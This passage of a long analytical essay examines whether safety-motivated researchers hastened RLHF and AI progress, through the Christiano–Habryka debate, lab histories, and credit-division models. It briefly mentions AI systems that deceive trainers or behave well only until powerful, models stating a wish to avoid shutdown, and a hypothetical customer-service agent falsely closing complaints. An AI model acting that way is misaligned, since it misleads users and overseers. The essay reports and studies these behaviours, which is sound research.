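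| General product | OpenAI, with the InstructGPT paper in March 2022 and ChatGPT in November | Meta, with its Llama 2 chat models, July 2023 | 8 to 16 months |

The dates are firm, but some of the matches are only approximate. Warnell's agents learned from approval instead of comparisons, and eBay's reward model did not improve its translations. Böhm's program could only summarise. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, so Google may have reached the last stage a few months before Meta.

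The gaps are also a poor measure of delay. Everyone in the third column from the second row down worked after the 2017 paper came out, and all of them except the eBay team cite it or cite work that does. Copying a published method is faster than inventing it, so the real delay could be longer than the gap. But the delay could also be shorter, because researchers get little credit for publishing a method that already exists, and some who would otherwise have invented it may never have published anything on it.

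### Christiano and Habryka

In early 2023, Christiano argued that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". His team worked on it before it mattered commercially, and he thought others would have done so once it did. If RLHF had not been adopted, he thought the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well, and even then someone would have tried it. Others in AI safety had gone further, arguing that safety researchers should leave RLHF to the companies, which would need it for their products anyway.

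Christiano gave ChatGPT as an example. John Schulman's team built it, and Schulman had specialised in reinforcement learning long before he worked on language. Christiano argued that GPT-3's success would have drawn Schulman to language models anyway, and that he would then have built RLHF or something just as good.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate takes place, disagreed. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only laboratories focused on making AI more capable that had set up their own RLHF pipelines before ChatGPT, and he did not count Anthropic as a separate case because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also pointed out that Schulman was safety-motivated, and guessed that Schulman would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman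 wanted to make useful things.

Schulman had worked on both safety and general-purpose algorithms. In August 2024 he left OpenAI for Anthropic, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and six months later he left Anthropic for a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. His group at OpenAI published WebGPT, which used RLHF, in December 2021, but by then colleagues there had been applying RLHF to text for three years, so we can only guess what he would have done without them.

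Christiano's argument is convincing if only the safety motive disappears, because Schulman would still have been at OpenAI with GPT-3 and a strong interest in reinforcement learning. But without the safety-motivated researchers, Schulman would be gone too, going by Habryka's description, and Christiano's argument would depend on people he did not name.

Habryka also argued that if RLHF had been bound to happen, somebody else would have done it in the 1.5 years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually two and a half years. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, let in the first customers in June, and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A year and a half is closer to the time between GPT-3 and January 2022, when OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for customers.

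The correction gives OpenAI's rivals another year in which they failed to act, but this helps Habryka's case less than it seems to, because few of them had a model like GPT-3 for most of that time. DeepMind published its large model, Gopher, in December 2021. Meta released a model the size of GPT-3 in May 2022, which left it about six months before ChatGPT. Google is harder to excuse, because it had announced LaMDA in May 2021.

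Habryka also recalled telling RLHF researchers, before ChatGPT, that their work was removing a commercial bottleneck. He remembered Christiano and others replying that, if so, people trying to build products would already be working on it, though he admitted he might have the details wrong. That argument works only if companies quickly notice what would make their products better. If RLHF was responsible for much of ChatGPT's success, they did not, and it is more plausible that RLHF could have gone unused for years. Christiano, however, thought the chat interface and free access mattered more to ChatGPT's success than RLHF did.

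### DeepMind's pipelines

Habryka's claim about other laboratories is wrong as he stated it. DeepMind built two RLHF pipelines for language before ChatGPT came out.

The earlier one trained GopherCite, a version of Gopher that backs up each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-step loop. People rated and compared the model's answers. The researchers then fine-tuned Gopher on the answers rated plausible and well supported, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and ran reinforcement learning against it. They ran this loop four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions that needed longer explanations. They kept only contractors who agreed with the researchers' preferences on 85% of a set of test cases.

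DeepMind's GopherCite came out in the same month as the InstructGPT paper, so it did not copy InstructGPT. But Menick and colleagues said their training followed the 2017 paper and OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers on language. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of GopherCite, had started OpenAI's language team.

Sparrow followed in September 2022, with Irving as the last-named author. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wanted a chatbot that was helpful, correct and harmless, and wrote 23 rules for it, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Contractors chose the best of several replies. In a separate task, they tried to talk the model into breaking a rule they had been given, then reported whether they had succeeded. DeepMind trained one kind of reward model on the choices and another to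 predict whether a reply broke a given rule, and used both in reinforcement learning. Contractors who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

The new parts were asking raters about one rule at a time and the rule-based reward model. Glaese and colleagues took the cycle of collecting judgements and retraining from OpenAI's work on summarisation, and adapted their three goals from Anthropic's "helpful, honest, and harmless". They hoped to later add debate, the proposal that Irving had joined OpenAI to work on.

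Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams that did not descend from Christiano's colleagues. GopherCite and Sparrow do not meet that standard because of Irving's role. DeepMind as a whole is an awkward test of whether RLHF needed safety-motivated researchers, since co-founder Shane Legg was writing about the dangers of advanced AI before the company existed.

A third DeepMind project comes closer. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company's Interactive Agents Team trained agents in a simulated playroom to follow spoken-style instructions, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. The team said it used human judgements because nobody can write a reward function for "set a cup down near you". It did not mention misaligned AI as a motive.

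These researchers also changed the method to suit their problem. Two five-minute sessions in different rooms with different instructions are hard to compare, so people watched one recording and marked the moments when the agent got closer to its goal or further away. The researchers turned each mark into a comparison, so a mark of progress counted as a preference for the situation after it over the one before. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a value for every moment, and the agent's reward was the change in value from one moment to the next.

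Suppose the value is 0.2 when the agent starts, 0.9 when it is holding the tissue roll, and 0.2 again if it drops the roll. The agent gains 0.7 by picking up the roll and loses 0.7 by dropping it, so it earns nothing overall if it keeps picking it up and dropping it. This design removes the incentive to repeat promising steps for endless praise, as the kitchen robot Sophie could have done.

The team collected about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 five-minute recordings, or roughly 30,000 hours of play. With reinforcement learning, the agents reached more than 90% of the success rate of people doing the same tasks. The paper came out in the month ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT did not influence the work. The project shows that researchers without a safety framing would pay for human judgements on a very large scale. Whether they would have thought of the method unaided is unclear, because the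 team cites the 2017 paper, both of OpenAI's early language papers, and the Paris group's work of 2012 and 2014.

### Google, Meta and the Chinese developers

Outside DeepMind, Habryka's claim holds up well. Glaese and colleagues compared Sparrow with Google's LaMDA and with two Meta chatbots, SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3, and noted that none of the other three used reinforcement learning. All these systems used human judgements or could have. Google's researchers reported in *LaMDA* (2022) that labelled data amounting to less than 0.001% of the model's original training data had made it noticeably better and safer. BlenderBot 3 collected a yes-or-no rating of each reply and asked people to suggest a better one. Neither company went on to use reinforcement learning in 2022, although the method had been published and both had the staff to do it.

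After ChatGPT, they moved quickly. Meta published its method eight months later in *Llama 2* (2023), and the debts are easy to trace.

- The formula for training the reward model is the one in the InstructGPT paper, with an addition of Meta's own. Annotators also said how much better the preferred answer was, and the reward model had to leave a wider margin between answers that were further apart.
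- Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because Anthropic and others had found that the two can conflict.
- While Meta's annotators were still working, the team started its reward models on public comparisons. About 356,000 of those came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta eventually collected far more of its own, but it kept all of Anthropic's data on harmful answers in the final safety model.
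- Through the fourth version of the model, the team trained by generating many answers to a prompt, picking the one with the highest predicted reward, and fine-tuning on it. It added Schulman's algorithm, PPO, only at the end.

Meta is the clearest case of a large company adopting RLHF for commercial and practical reasons. Its researchers worried about ordinary misuse of a product, such as models explaining how to make bombs. They could draw on almost everything safety-motivated researchers had published.

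Alibaba's researchers said in *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) that they followed the InstructGPT and 2017 papers. They took a preliminary training stage for the reward model from Anthropic and, like OpenAI, mixed in ordinary next-token training to stop the model from getting worse at standard tests. They thought supervised fine-tuning limited a model's creativity and its ability to generalise. In a test with 300 Chinese instructions, people preferred the version trained with RLHF to the supervised one. By April 2024, *ChatGLM-RLHF* treated the method as standard practice, stating that developers always apply RLHF on top of a supervised model.

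Copying RLHF was harder than these reports suggest. In July 2023, Zheng, Dou and Gao wrote in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, a Fudan University study, that stable RLHF training was "still a puzzle" and that the cost of trial and error kept many researchers out. They found that the most important thing was to limit how far the model moved from its starting point, which OpenAI's researchers had reported in 2019. If good researchers struggled to reproduce the method from published descriptions, a company without those descriptions would have needed much longer.

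None of these pipelines is independent of OpenAI's work, but this supports Habryka less than it appears to. Developers had no need to reinvent a method they could look up, so from about 2019 onwards we would expect no independent pipelines whether or not RLHF was inevitable.

### Discoveries that several people make at once

Sociologists have studied whether discoveries are inevitable by counting how often people make the same one independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 examples, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They argued that once a culture has the parts an invention needs, somebody will put them together. Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, argued that discoveries normally have several independent finders. When only one person makes a discovery, he thought, it is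 often because others heard about it and stopped working on it. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had made at least 32 discoveries that other people also made. Merton concluded that a great scientist does the work of many lesser ones, so losing one mostly delays discoveries rather than preventing them.

Twice in RLHF's history, separate teams produced similar work at about the same time. French and German teams introduced comparison methods in 2011, and Ziegler's and Böhm's teams both published summarisers in September 2019. Neither the 2017 system as a whole nor InstructGPT had a comparable counterpart.

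Lists like these leave out the discoveries that nobody made. Derek de Solla Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, gave a way to estimate how many might be missing. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching for an apple at random on a tree with 1,000 apples. The chance that nobody reaches for a given apple is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. The model predicts about 184 apples with two hands on them, 61 with three and 15 with four. Merton's collection had 179 discoveries with two finders, 51 with three and 17 with four.

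The match is good, so a world that produces as many double discoveries as ours could still leave more than a third of the available discoveries unmade at any given time.

The same model gives a rough answer for RLHF. About 368 of the 1,000 men reach for an apple that nobody else has chosen, and the other 632 each share theirs with at least one other man. So if one man stays at home, someone else still picks the apple he would have taken about 63% of the time. If the apple has the same chance of being picked each season, it has only about a 5% chance of still being on the tree after three. On these assumptions, RLHF was far more likely to be delayed than never to arrive, which agrees with Christiano, but nobody knows how long a season is.

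The weak point in applying this model to RLHF is its assumption that researchers search at random. Safety-motivated researchers looked for ways of learning from people that would still work on much more capable systems, while roboticists looked for ways to ask one person fewer questions. If few other people were working on the first problem, the chance of a replacement was lower than 63%.

Newer studies avoid some of the problems with hand-made lists. Michaël Bikard's *Idea Twins* (2020) described a way to find simultaneous discoveries automatically, by looking for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite together. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's *Scooped!* (2025) used an international database of protein structures to identify teams racing to solve the same structure. Teams that lost the race were only 2.5% less likely to publish. Most of them had nearly finished, so removing the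 winner would have delayed the result only slightly.

But biologists usually know which proteins they want structures for. Researchers race for a result only if several of them believe it is there to be found, and according to Christiano, few machine learning researchers believed in RLHF until the 2017 results came out.

### A history without the worriers

In October 2025 David Manheim, an AI risk and policy researcher, published an alternative history in which nobody takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously outside science fiction. In it, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist, and Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies develop language models slowly and sell them as dull business software.

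In this story, companies spend little on human preference data because it is expensive and they think they can block bad outputs with a list of forbidden words. Customers have to deal with the models' flaws themselves. In 2025 a telecoms company's automated agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already called. By 2026 academic researchers report that reinforcement learning from human preferences, which sellers call "variance control", reduces customer complaints but makes the staff who supervise the system complacent.

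In Manheim's scenario, RLHF arrives about four years after InstructGPT. Most of the delay is in computing. Companies reach the computing scale of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, only in 2025, about three years late. Human feedback follows within roughly a year, so RLHF is barely late relative to the models that need it.

His reason for the shortage of preference data is also doubtful. Even the top of Lambert's price range for a set of comparisons, $1 million, is small compared with the cost of training a large model. Google paid crowdworkers to label LaMDA's replies, and DeepMind's playroom project paid for millions of marks. In 2022 those companies lacked a strong reason to use the labels for reinforcement learning.

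One reader who replied to Manheim expected a world much more like ours, with progress perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. The reader argued that thinking machines were already familiar from philosophy classes, Deep Blue's chess victory and science fiction, and that engineers would have wanted better chatbots whether or not anyone was warning about AI. Manheim answered that people who argue this way assume that technology is predetermined. He pointed to solar power, where interest collapsed for a couple of decades when the excitement and the market went away. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook would have made language models their priority.

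Another reader suggested that companion chatbots such as Replika would have led companies back to language models, and that public anger about harm to users would then have forced them to teach the models human values. Manheim pointed out that Replika itself improved by switching to a model based on OpenAI's GPT-2. The reader conceded that this was unlikely, since companies had in fact done little about chatbots that behaved badly.

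Manheim said that his story was not evidence. It is most useful for separating two effects of removing the whole safety movement, the loss of ideas and the loss of companies. Most of the delay in his timeline comes from losing the companies, so the timeline would be different if OpenAI had existed without its alignment researchers.

### How much later

The ranges below show how much later each stage would have come. Only the first is firm. The others are judgements based on firm dates.

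| Stage | Likely delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Basic idea | None | Firm: researchers without a safety motive published it first |
| Deep-learning version | A few months to two years | Judgement from near-equivalents in 2017 to 2019 |
| Language-model version | None to two years | Firm that a small version existed; judgement for large models |
| General product, if only the safety motive is missing | Six months to two years | Judgement, resting mainly on Schulman |
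| General product, if the researchers are missing too | One to three years | Judgement from how long Meta and OpenAI took |

The low end of the estimate for the deep-learning version assumes that someone like Warnell or the eBay team would have gone slightly further. The parts were all available by 2016. The high end is the date of Böhm's summariser, whose makers came from research on language and preferences. Chance played some part in how convincing the 2017 paper was. Christiano had considered using feedback from a program, as most earlier researchers had, until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use people from the start.

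Böhm's summariser is also the basis for the low end of the estimate for language. The high end allows for the difference between a program that only summarises and a large general model. OpenAI publicly released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, so a university group could have tried RLHF on it from then on, although it would still have had to learn how to get reliable work from contractors.

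The delay at the product stage is the least certain. Meta took 8 months after ChatGPT, or 16 after the InstructGPT paper, to reach this stage, even though it already had the recipe, some of the data and proof of demand. A company without these would probably not have been faster, so a year is a reasonable minimum delay if the safety-motivated researchers had been missing. The maximum can be estimated from Irving's larger team, which he started in 2018, about four years before the InstructGPT paper came out. If Google had started in 2021, when it announced LaMDA, and had learned at the same pace, it would have finished in 2025, three years late. Starting with a stronger model would have shortened that delay, while having less reason to persist through the early failures would have lengthened it.

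If only the safety motive had been missing, Schulman could have started work on RLHF at OpenAI in 2020, with GPT-3, experienced engineers and paying customers. If the work had taken four years, RLHF would have arrived in 2024, two years late. He would probably have needed less time, since he already knew reinforcement learning and could have skipped some of the experiments on stories and news summaries. But he would have had to discover for himself that contractors need training and supervision, which Irving's and Christiano's teams worked out between 2018 and 2020.

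## How much credit or blame do safety researchers deserve?

Without safety-motivated researchers, a general product trained with RLHF would probably have arrived one to three years later. How much credit or blame they deserve for this depends on how responsibility is divided among the several groups that produced RLHF together, and on whether having RLHF sooner made the arrival of advanced AI safer or more dangerous.

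### Two ways to divide the credit

Suppose that by a certain date people have had 24 months of use from chatbots trained with RLHF. If companies had worked alone, they would have started a year later, and people would have had 12 months of use. If safety researchers had worked alone, people would have had none, because the researchers would have had no large models and no customers. These three numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

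One way to assign credit is to ask what would be missing without each group. Without the safety researchers, 12 months would be missing, so they get credit for 12. Without industry, all 24 would be missing, so industry gets credit for 24. That adds up to 36 months of credit for only 24 months, because the 12 months that needed both groups count twice.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another method in 1953. Each group's credit is what it adds when it joins the groups already present, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

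| Order of arrival | Added by industry | Added by safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, then safety researchers | 12 | 12 |
| Safety researchers, then industry | 24 | 0 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 18 | 6 |

The averages add up to 24. Industry keeps the 12 months it could have produced alone, and the two groups split the rest.

The two methods suit different purposes. A researcher deciding in 2017 whether to work on RLHF needed the first method, because the decision would shift RLHF's arrival by 12 months however people later shared the credit. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a prize or a bill for damages, where the shares have to add up.

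However, the Shapley value depends on choices that have little to do with what anyone did. If we do the same calculation two years later, people have had 48 months of use instead of the 36 they would have had without the safety researchers. The safety researchers still get 6 months, so their share falls from a quarter to an eighth. The result also changes if we keep the original date but count the safety researchers as two teams, both of which were needed for the speed-up. Each team then gets 4 months and industry gets 16, so the safety researchers get 8 months in total instead of 6.

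### Days or months

In early 2023 Christiano and Habryka argued about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive, which is a more relevant measure of harm than months of chatbot use.

Christiano later added a footnote with what he called a wild guess. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not the top 10. He guessed he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about 4.4 days.

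They are also compatible with a delay of a year or more in RLHF itself, because powerful AI depends on chips, data, algorithms and money, and RLHF mostly affects the money. Christiano also counted only his own contribution, and other safety-motivated people worked on the same projects.

Christiano expected safety researchers to have sped up AI only a little, because they are a small part of the field, they are not trying to speed it up, and each extra person working on a problem adds less than the one before. He accepted that the details of a particular case could outweigh these general reasons. Habryka thought ChatGPT was such a case, and estimated that it had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. When Christiano questioned the figure, Habryka explained how he could arrive at it.

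1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was somewhere between $200 billion and $500 billion, including what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally.
2. Investment varies by about 50% from year to year, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. About half of that variation depends on which products succeed, which leaves $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be between 8% and 20% of this, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

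Christiano had objected that if every important event got this much credit, including GPT-3, Google's decisions and Microsoft's willingness to invest, the effects would add up to far more than the total. But he later pointed out that independent influences partly cancel out, because some raise investment and others lower it. A hundred influences of $10 billion each typically produce a net change of only about $100 billion, since the net change grows with the square root of their number. So there is room for many effects as large as the one Habryka claimed.

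Another reader thought the totals were too high. If each of four big companies had spent $50 billion on AI, at $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment per employee, each would have needed about 55,000 AI employees, out of a total staff of 100,000 to 200,000. The reader guessed that the major companies were spending about $50 billion between them. If so, $10 billion from one chatbot is harder to believe, but it would matter more if it were right.

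Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was willing to accept the $10 billion. They still disagreed about what it did.

| Step | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Investment due to ChatGPT | About $10 billion | Probably accepts this, as 2% to 5% of the total |
| Effect of that money alone | 3 to 5 times that of average AI spending, because more of it aims directly at general AI | 1 to 2 weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasts one year |
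| Other effects | A race between Microsoft and Google, and investment that attracts more investment | More people entering the field |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's effect | At least half | Small, because supervised training on good conversations would have done nearly as well |

Christiano's estimate that the money was worth 1 to 2 weeks can be checked with simple arithmetic. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 2% to 5% for a year would add 1 to 2.6 weeks of progress, and diminishing returns would make it less. Multiplying his estimate by Habryka's factor of 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka raised this to 8 to 16 weeks, mainly to allow for some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

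Habryka's and Christiano's estimates of ChatGPT's effect differ by a factor of four to eight. They also disagree about RLHF's share of that effect, which multiplies the gap by a similar factor. Half of Habryka's estimate is 4 to 8 weeks. If RLHF's share was a tenth, a figure invented here to stand for Christiano's "small", his estimate for RLHF comes to one to three days.

Christiano also thought it misleading to assume the money would never have come otherwise. In his view, ChatGPT had such an effect because people didn't realise how good language models had become, and they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT, so on this view much of the $10 billion came only a few months early. Habryka was more worried about lasting changes, such as two huge companies with a new interest in resisting regulation. One reader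 replied that big companies often welcome rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't.

Habryka and Christiano both got their numbers by multiplying guesses together. After analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. The dispute over RLHF's role looks easier to settle, because it depends on how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built without RLHF. Comparisons of OpenAI's text-davinci models support Christiano's view for ordinary answers, but they provide little evidence about how the models handle hostile users.

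### What RLHF was supposed to make possible

Christiano never expected RLHF to be enough. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected problems when the consequences became too hard to judge, or when a system behaved well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. RLHF was the version of this approach he could build, and he hoped building it would lead to fixes for these problems.

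The first benefit he claimed was that RLHF provided a basis for harder work. Debate and similar proposals need a model that learns from expensive human judgements, so researchers have to get that part working first. It is also hard to interest anyone in a speculative flaw in RLHF before someone has built an RLHF system. Another researcher agreed that human feedback alone would probably end in disaster, but added that it gave more ambitious methods a realistic baseline to beat and moved AI companies away from rewards that a computer can calculate.

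Christiano thought the most convincing argument against the value of his own work was that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others, who would have built it by the time it was needed, and worked on methods that suited small models instead. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results with medium-sized versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the work that was supposed to follow RLHF did not go well until models were larger.

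Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, described the same disappointment to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023. He said that debate requires two models to argue coherently enough for a person to judge them, and that model quality had limited the attempts. He drew the opposite lesson, that safety researchers need the largest models available.

A second benefit was experience of how these systems fail. Christiano thought safety researchers were too confident in weak arguments about what would go wrong, and that building a system teaches more than predicting its faults. For example, OpenAI's teams saw a reward model give its highest scores to the summaries people liked least, a small, measurable case of a problem that safety researchers had only described. They also learned how to manage contractors, and Christiano thought such practical knowledge would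 carry over to other methods. He said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, often dismissed plans as too complicated to work when they were not much more complex than RLHF with AI systems helping the human judges.

The last benefit is a lower risk of sudden jumps in progress. If nobody had made language models easy to use, people would have underestimated them for longer and invested less. Once they noticed, investment would have risen sharply, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt. Christiano preferred that training a transformative AI system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because at the lower cost developers could quickly spend much more. He believed that most useful safety work would happen when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study, so he valued an extra year at that point more than an extra year earlier.

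Someone who thinks early years are just as useful for safety work, or that governments need them to prepare, has little reason to accept this trade. And if RLHF brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, as Christiano's own numbers imply, it can't have done much to smooth out a jump either.

The claim that others would have built RLHF anyway raises a similar difficulty. One critic told Christiano that if this was true, his work was neutral at best. He answered that doing something sooner and in a different way matters a great deal, and that this is the main effect of most science. He thought it was worth steering developers towards a clean method with a reward they could adjust, before they settled on something cruder. But if doing it sooner matters for the benefits, it also matters for the harms, so a defender of RLHF has to show that the benefits of the extra time outweigh the harms.

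### More useful models, better hidden problems

The main objection to RLHF is that it makes AI more useful and therefore more profitable, and the profits pay for more dangerous systems. Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, and that others would have developed it once it mattered more. He also thought it unwise in principle to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

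The comparison to a better tax form leaves out investment. A popular chatbot helps pay for the next model, and a better tax form has no similar effect.

Both sides agree that RLHF adds little raw ability. In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether RLHF makes a model smarter or only makes it seem smarter to people, and Amodei thought it did neither. He said that it "bridges the gap between the human and the model", like helping a brilliant person who can't explain anything. He also used the word "unhobbling", meaning the removal of something that stops a model from using abilities it already has. He said this takes fairly little computation because a strong language model is already most of the way there.

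If Amodei is right, RLHF affects how soon people can use a given level of ability, but not how soon that ability exists. That fits both Christiano's view that any harm is indirect and Habryka's view that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI, since a model that can't communicate is hard to sell. The size of the harm depends on how much those sales speed up the next model by attracting investment, and the estimates of that are guesses.

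Another objection is that RLHF hides problems instead of solving them. People reward behaviour that looks good to them, and that can include bad behaviour. Amodei accepted part of this when he told Fridman that people look at each answer only briefly, and that what they prefer in the moment may not be what they want in the long run. A company might mistake a well-mannered model for a safe one and stop looking for problems.

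Christiano had two replies. First, researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately use a weak judge and let a stronger one check the results, which makes hidden failures easier to study. Second, without RLHF, a company that wanted to cover up a problem would use cruder tricks or adopt RLHF later. He thought it unrealistic to expect visible, embarrassing faults to force companies into deep solutions. The first reply is stronger for researchers inside AI companies than for outsiders, who usually see only the finished product.

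Some safety researchers also thought RLHF was more dangerous than training a model to imitate people. They argued that a model that only predicts text stays close to what humans write, while RLHF pushes it towards a character that pursues goals. Christiano answered that nearly all the differences they described already come from supervised fine-tuning. One popular example of RLHF's strange effects, a loss of variety in a model's writing, came from text-davinci-002, which was trained without reinforcement learning. A participant in the discussion added that Anthropic had found large models without RLHF giving much the same worrying answers, such as saying they wished to avoid being shut down.

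Christiano agreed that if training AI on human judgements could never work for very capable systems, most of the benefits he claimed would disappear, and RLHF would also have distracted people from that limitation. But he did not think the arguments showed that it could never work. He said that most of the difficulties arise only above human ability, and that nobody knows how far above. He thought the case that systems would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple precautions could support a probability of 50% but not 90%. People who put the probability closer to 90% have good reason to judge RLHF much more harshly, even if they accept all his estimates of how little it sped things up.

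### The charge about scaling

Christiano thought the larger argument against safety-motivated researchers was about the language models themselves, because some of the people most worried about AI also did the most to make these models bigger.

Amodei has many times connected his work on human feedback with scaling up language models. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao, who later wrote a book about OpenAI, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with". He wanted one strong enough to discuss human values with people. Hao reports that he wanted to take human feedback beyond simulated robots doing backflips. OpenAI's GPT-1 was too limited, so Amodei and other safety researchers joined its creator, Alec Radford, and trained larger and larger versions, which led to GPT-2.

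Amodei went further in a recorded conversation Anthropic released between its founders, most of whom had worked on these models. He said that RLHF on top of language models "was the whole reason for scaling these models up", since the earlier ones weren't smart enough for it. His co-founder Chris Olah added another reason, that the safety team wanted to forecast trends in AI so that people would take AI and the problem of safety seriously.

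"The whole reason" is probably too strong. Amodei told Patel that he had come to believe in scaling between 2014 and 2017, first through speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, where bigger networks with more data kept doing better. GPT-1, which could learn many other tasks with a little extra training, convinced him that scaling would work for language too. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, he said his group at OpenAI strongly believed both that models would keep improving with more computing power and that they needed something besides scale. Human feedback fits the second belief, but the first would have been a reason to build large models even without it.

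The scaling was also unusually fast. According to Hao, Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a computer containing 10,000 of the best chips available, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for GPT-3. At the time, a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues preferred to scale more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the model, to have time to make it safe before less careful competitors caught up.

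But Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and that researchers at Meta asked their leaders for similar resources. GPT-3 also increased interest in large models in China, although the big technology companies there treated them as one more research project. Geoffrey Irving had already brought a memo in favour of scaling from OpenAI and circulated it at DeepMind. In January 2020 several of Anthropic's future founders had published the scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more computing power, data and parameters. Anyone who wanted to persuade an executive to pay for a larger model could use them.

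In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), the founders explain why they thought building large models was compatible with safety. Dario Amodei compared large models to a computing cluster or an office, which an organisation needs whatever it intends to do. He thought safety depended on what developers build on top of a model. This makes sense for a model that stays inside a laboratory, but it is less convincing for GPT-3, because its existence changed what competitors did, whatever OpenAI built on top of it.

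OpenAI might have scaled up without Amodei, but probably more slowly, since colleagues were arguing for a slower approach. Ilya Sutskever, who directed OpenAI's scaling work, had believed in it early, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who led the company, supported it for their own reasons. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group generally felt OpenAI's leadership was on board with scaling, although many people inside and outside the company were not.

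Hao doubts that any other company would have done it. She found that Google, DeepMind and Silicon Valley investors committed huge sums to scaling only after ChatGPT. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, had urged his colleagues to train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until after ChatGPT.

Habryka's estimates also suggest that scaling affected total investment more than RLHF did. He guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had a larger effect than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Someone who accepts his estimates and blames safety researchers for RLHF because of its effect on investment should blame them at least as much for GPT-3, though they shared that work with colleagues who had other motives.

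### Does safety research speed up deployment?

In 2025 a critic used Hao's reporting to argue that Anthropic's founders had in effect been "moderate accelerationists". The critic guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's group had removed most of the obstacles. The critic argued that RLHF turned GPT into something companies could sell, but that the safety it provided was superficial and any company would have added it under pressure from customers and regulators. The critic acknowledged that this was not a balanced analysis. Two of its claims are also in tension, because if any company would have added the same safety training, RLHF contributed less to the speed-up than scaling did.

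A reader of the founders' conversation raised the same worry about the tests that safety researchers now write to measure what AI can do. If forecasting progress helped speed it up, these tests may too, by giving developers a target.

An older essay describes the mechanism more generally. A company that can't stop its cleaning robot from occasionally killing a baby won't sell the robot, because nobody would buy it. Research that makes a system do what its owner wants therefore makes the company more likely to release it. This is a problem if the company accepts more risk than everyone else would, because most of the harm would fall on others.

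Suppose that an AI system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a company will release it only if the chance is below 10%. If safety research reduces the chance to 8%, the company releases the system, and the risk to the world rises from zero to 8%. If the company would have released it anyway, the same research cuts the risk from 20% to 8%. So whether safety research raises or lowers the risk depends on whether companies would really hold back dangerous systems.

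The essay's author thought companies would do some safety research themselves, such as stopping a chatbot from making racist remarks, because they keep much of the benefit. Outsiders who do it add little safety and free the companies' staff for other work. Abstract research on future systems is more likely to be work that nobody else would do, but the author thought it could do more harm in the worst case, since it might supply the crucial step that makes an unsafe system profitable. RLHF began as work that few others wanted to do, and companies became willing to pay for it once language models were good enough to sell.

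The charge against RLHF doesn't apply equally to all safety research. Amodei told Fridman that Anthropic's work on interpretability, which tries to find out what happens inside a model, had no commercial use in its first three or four years, though he expected it to have one eventually.

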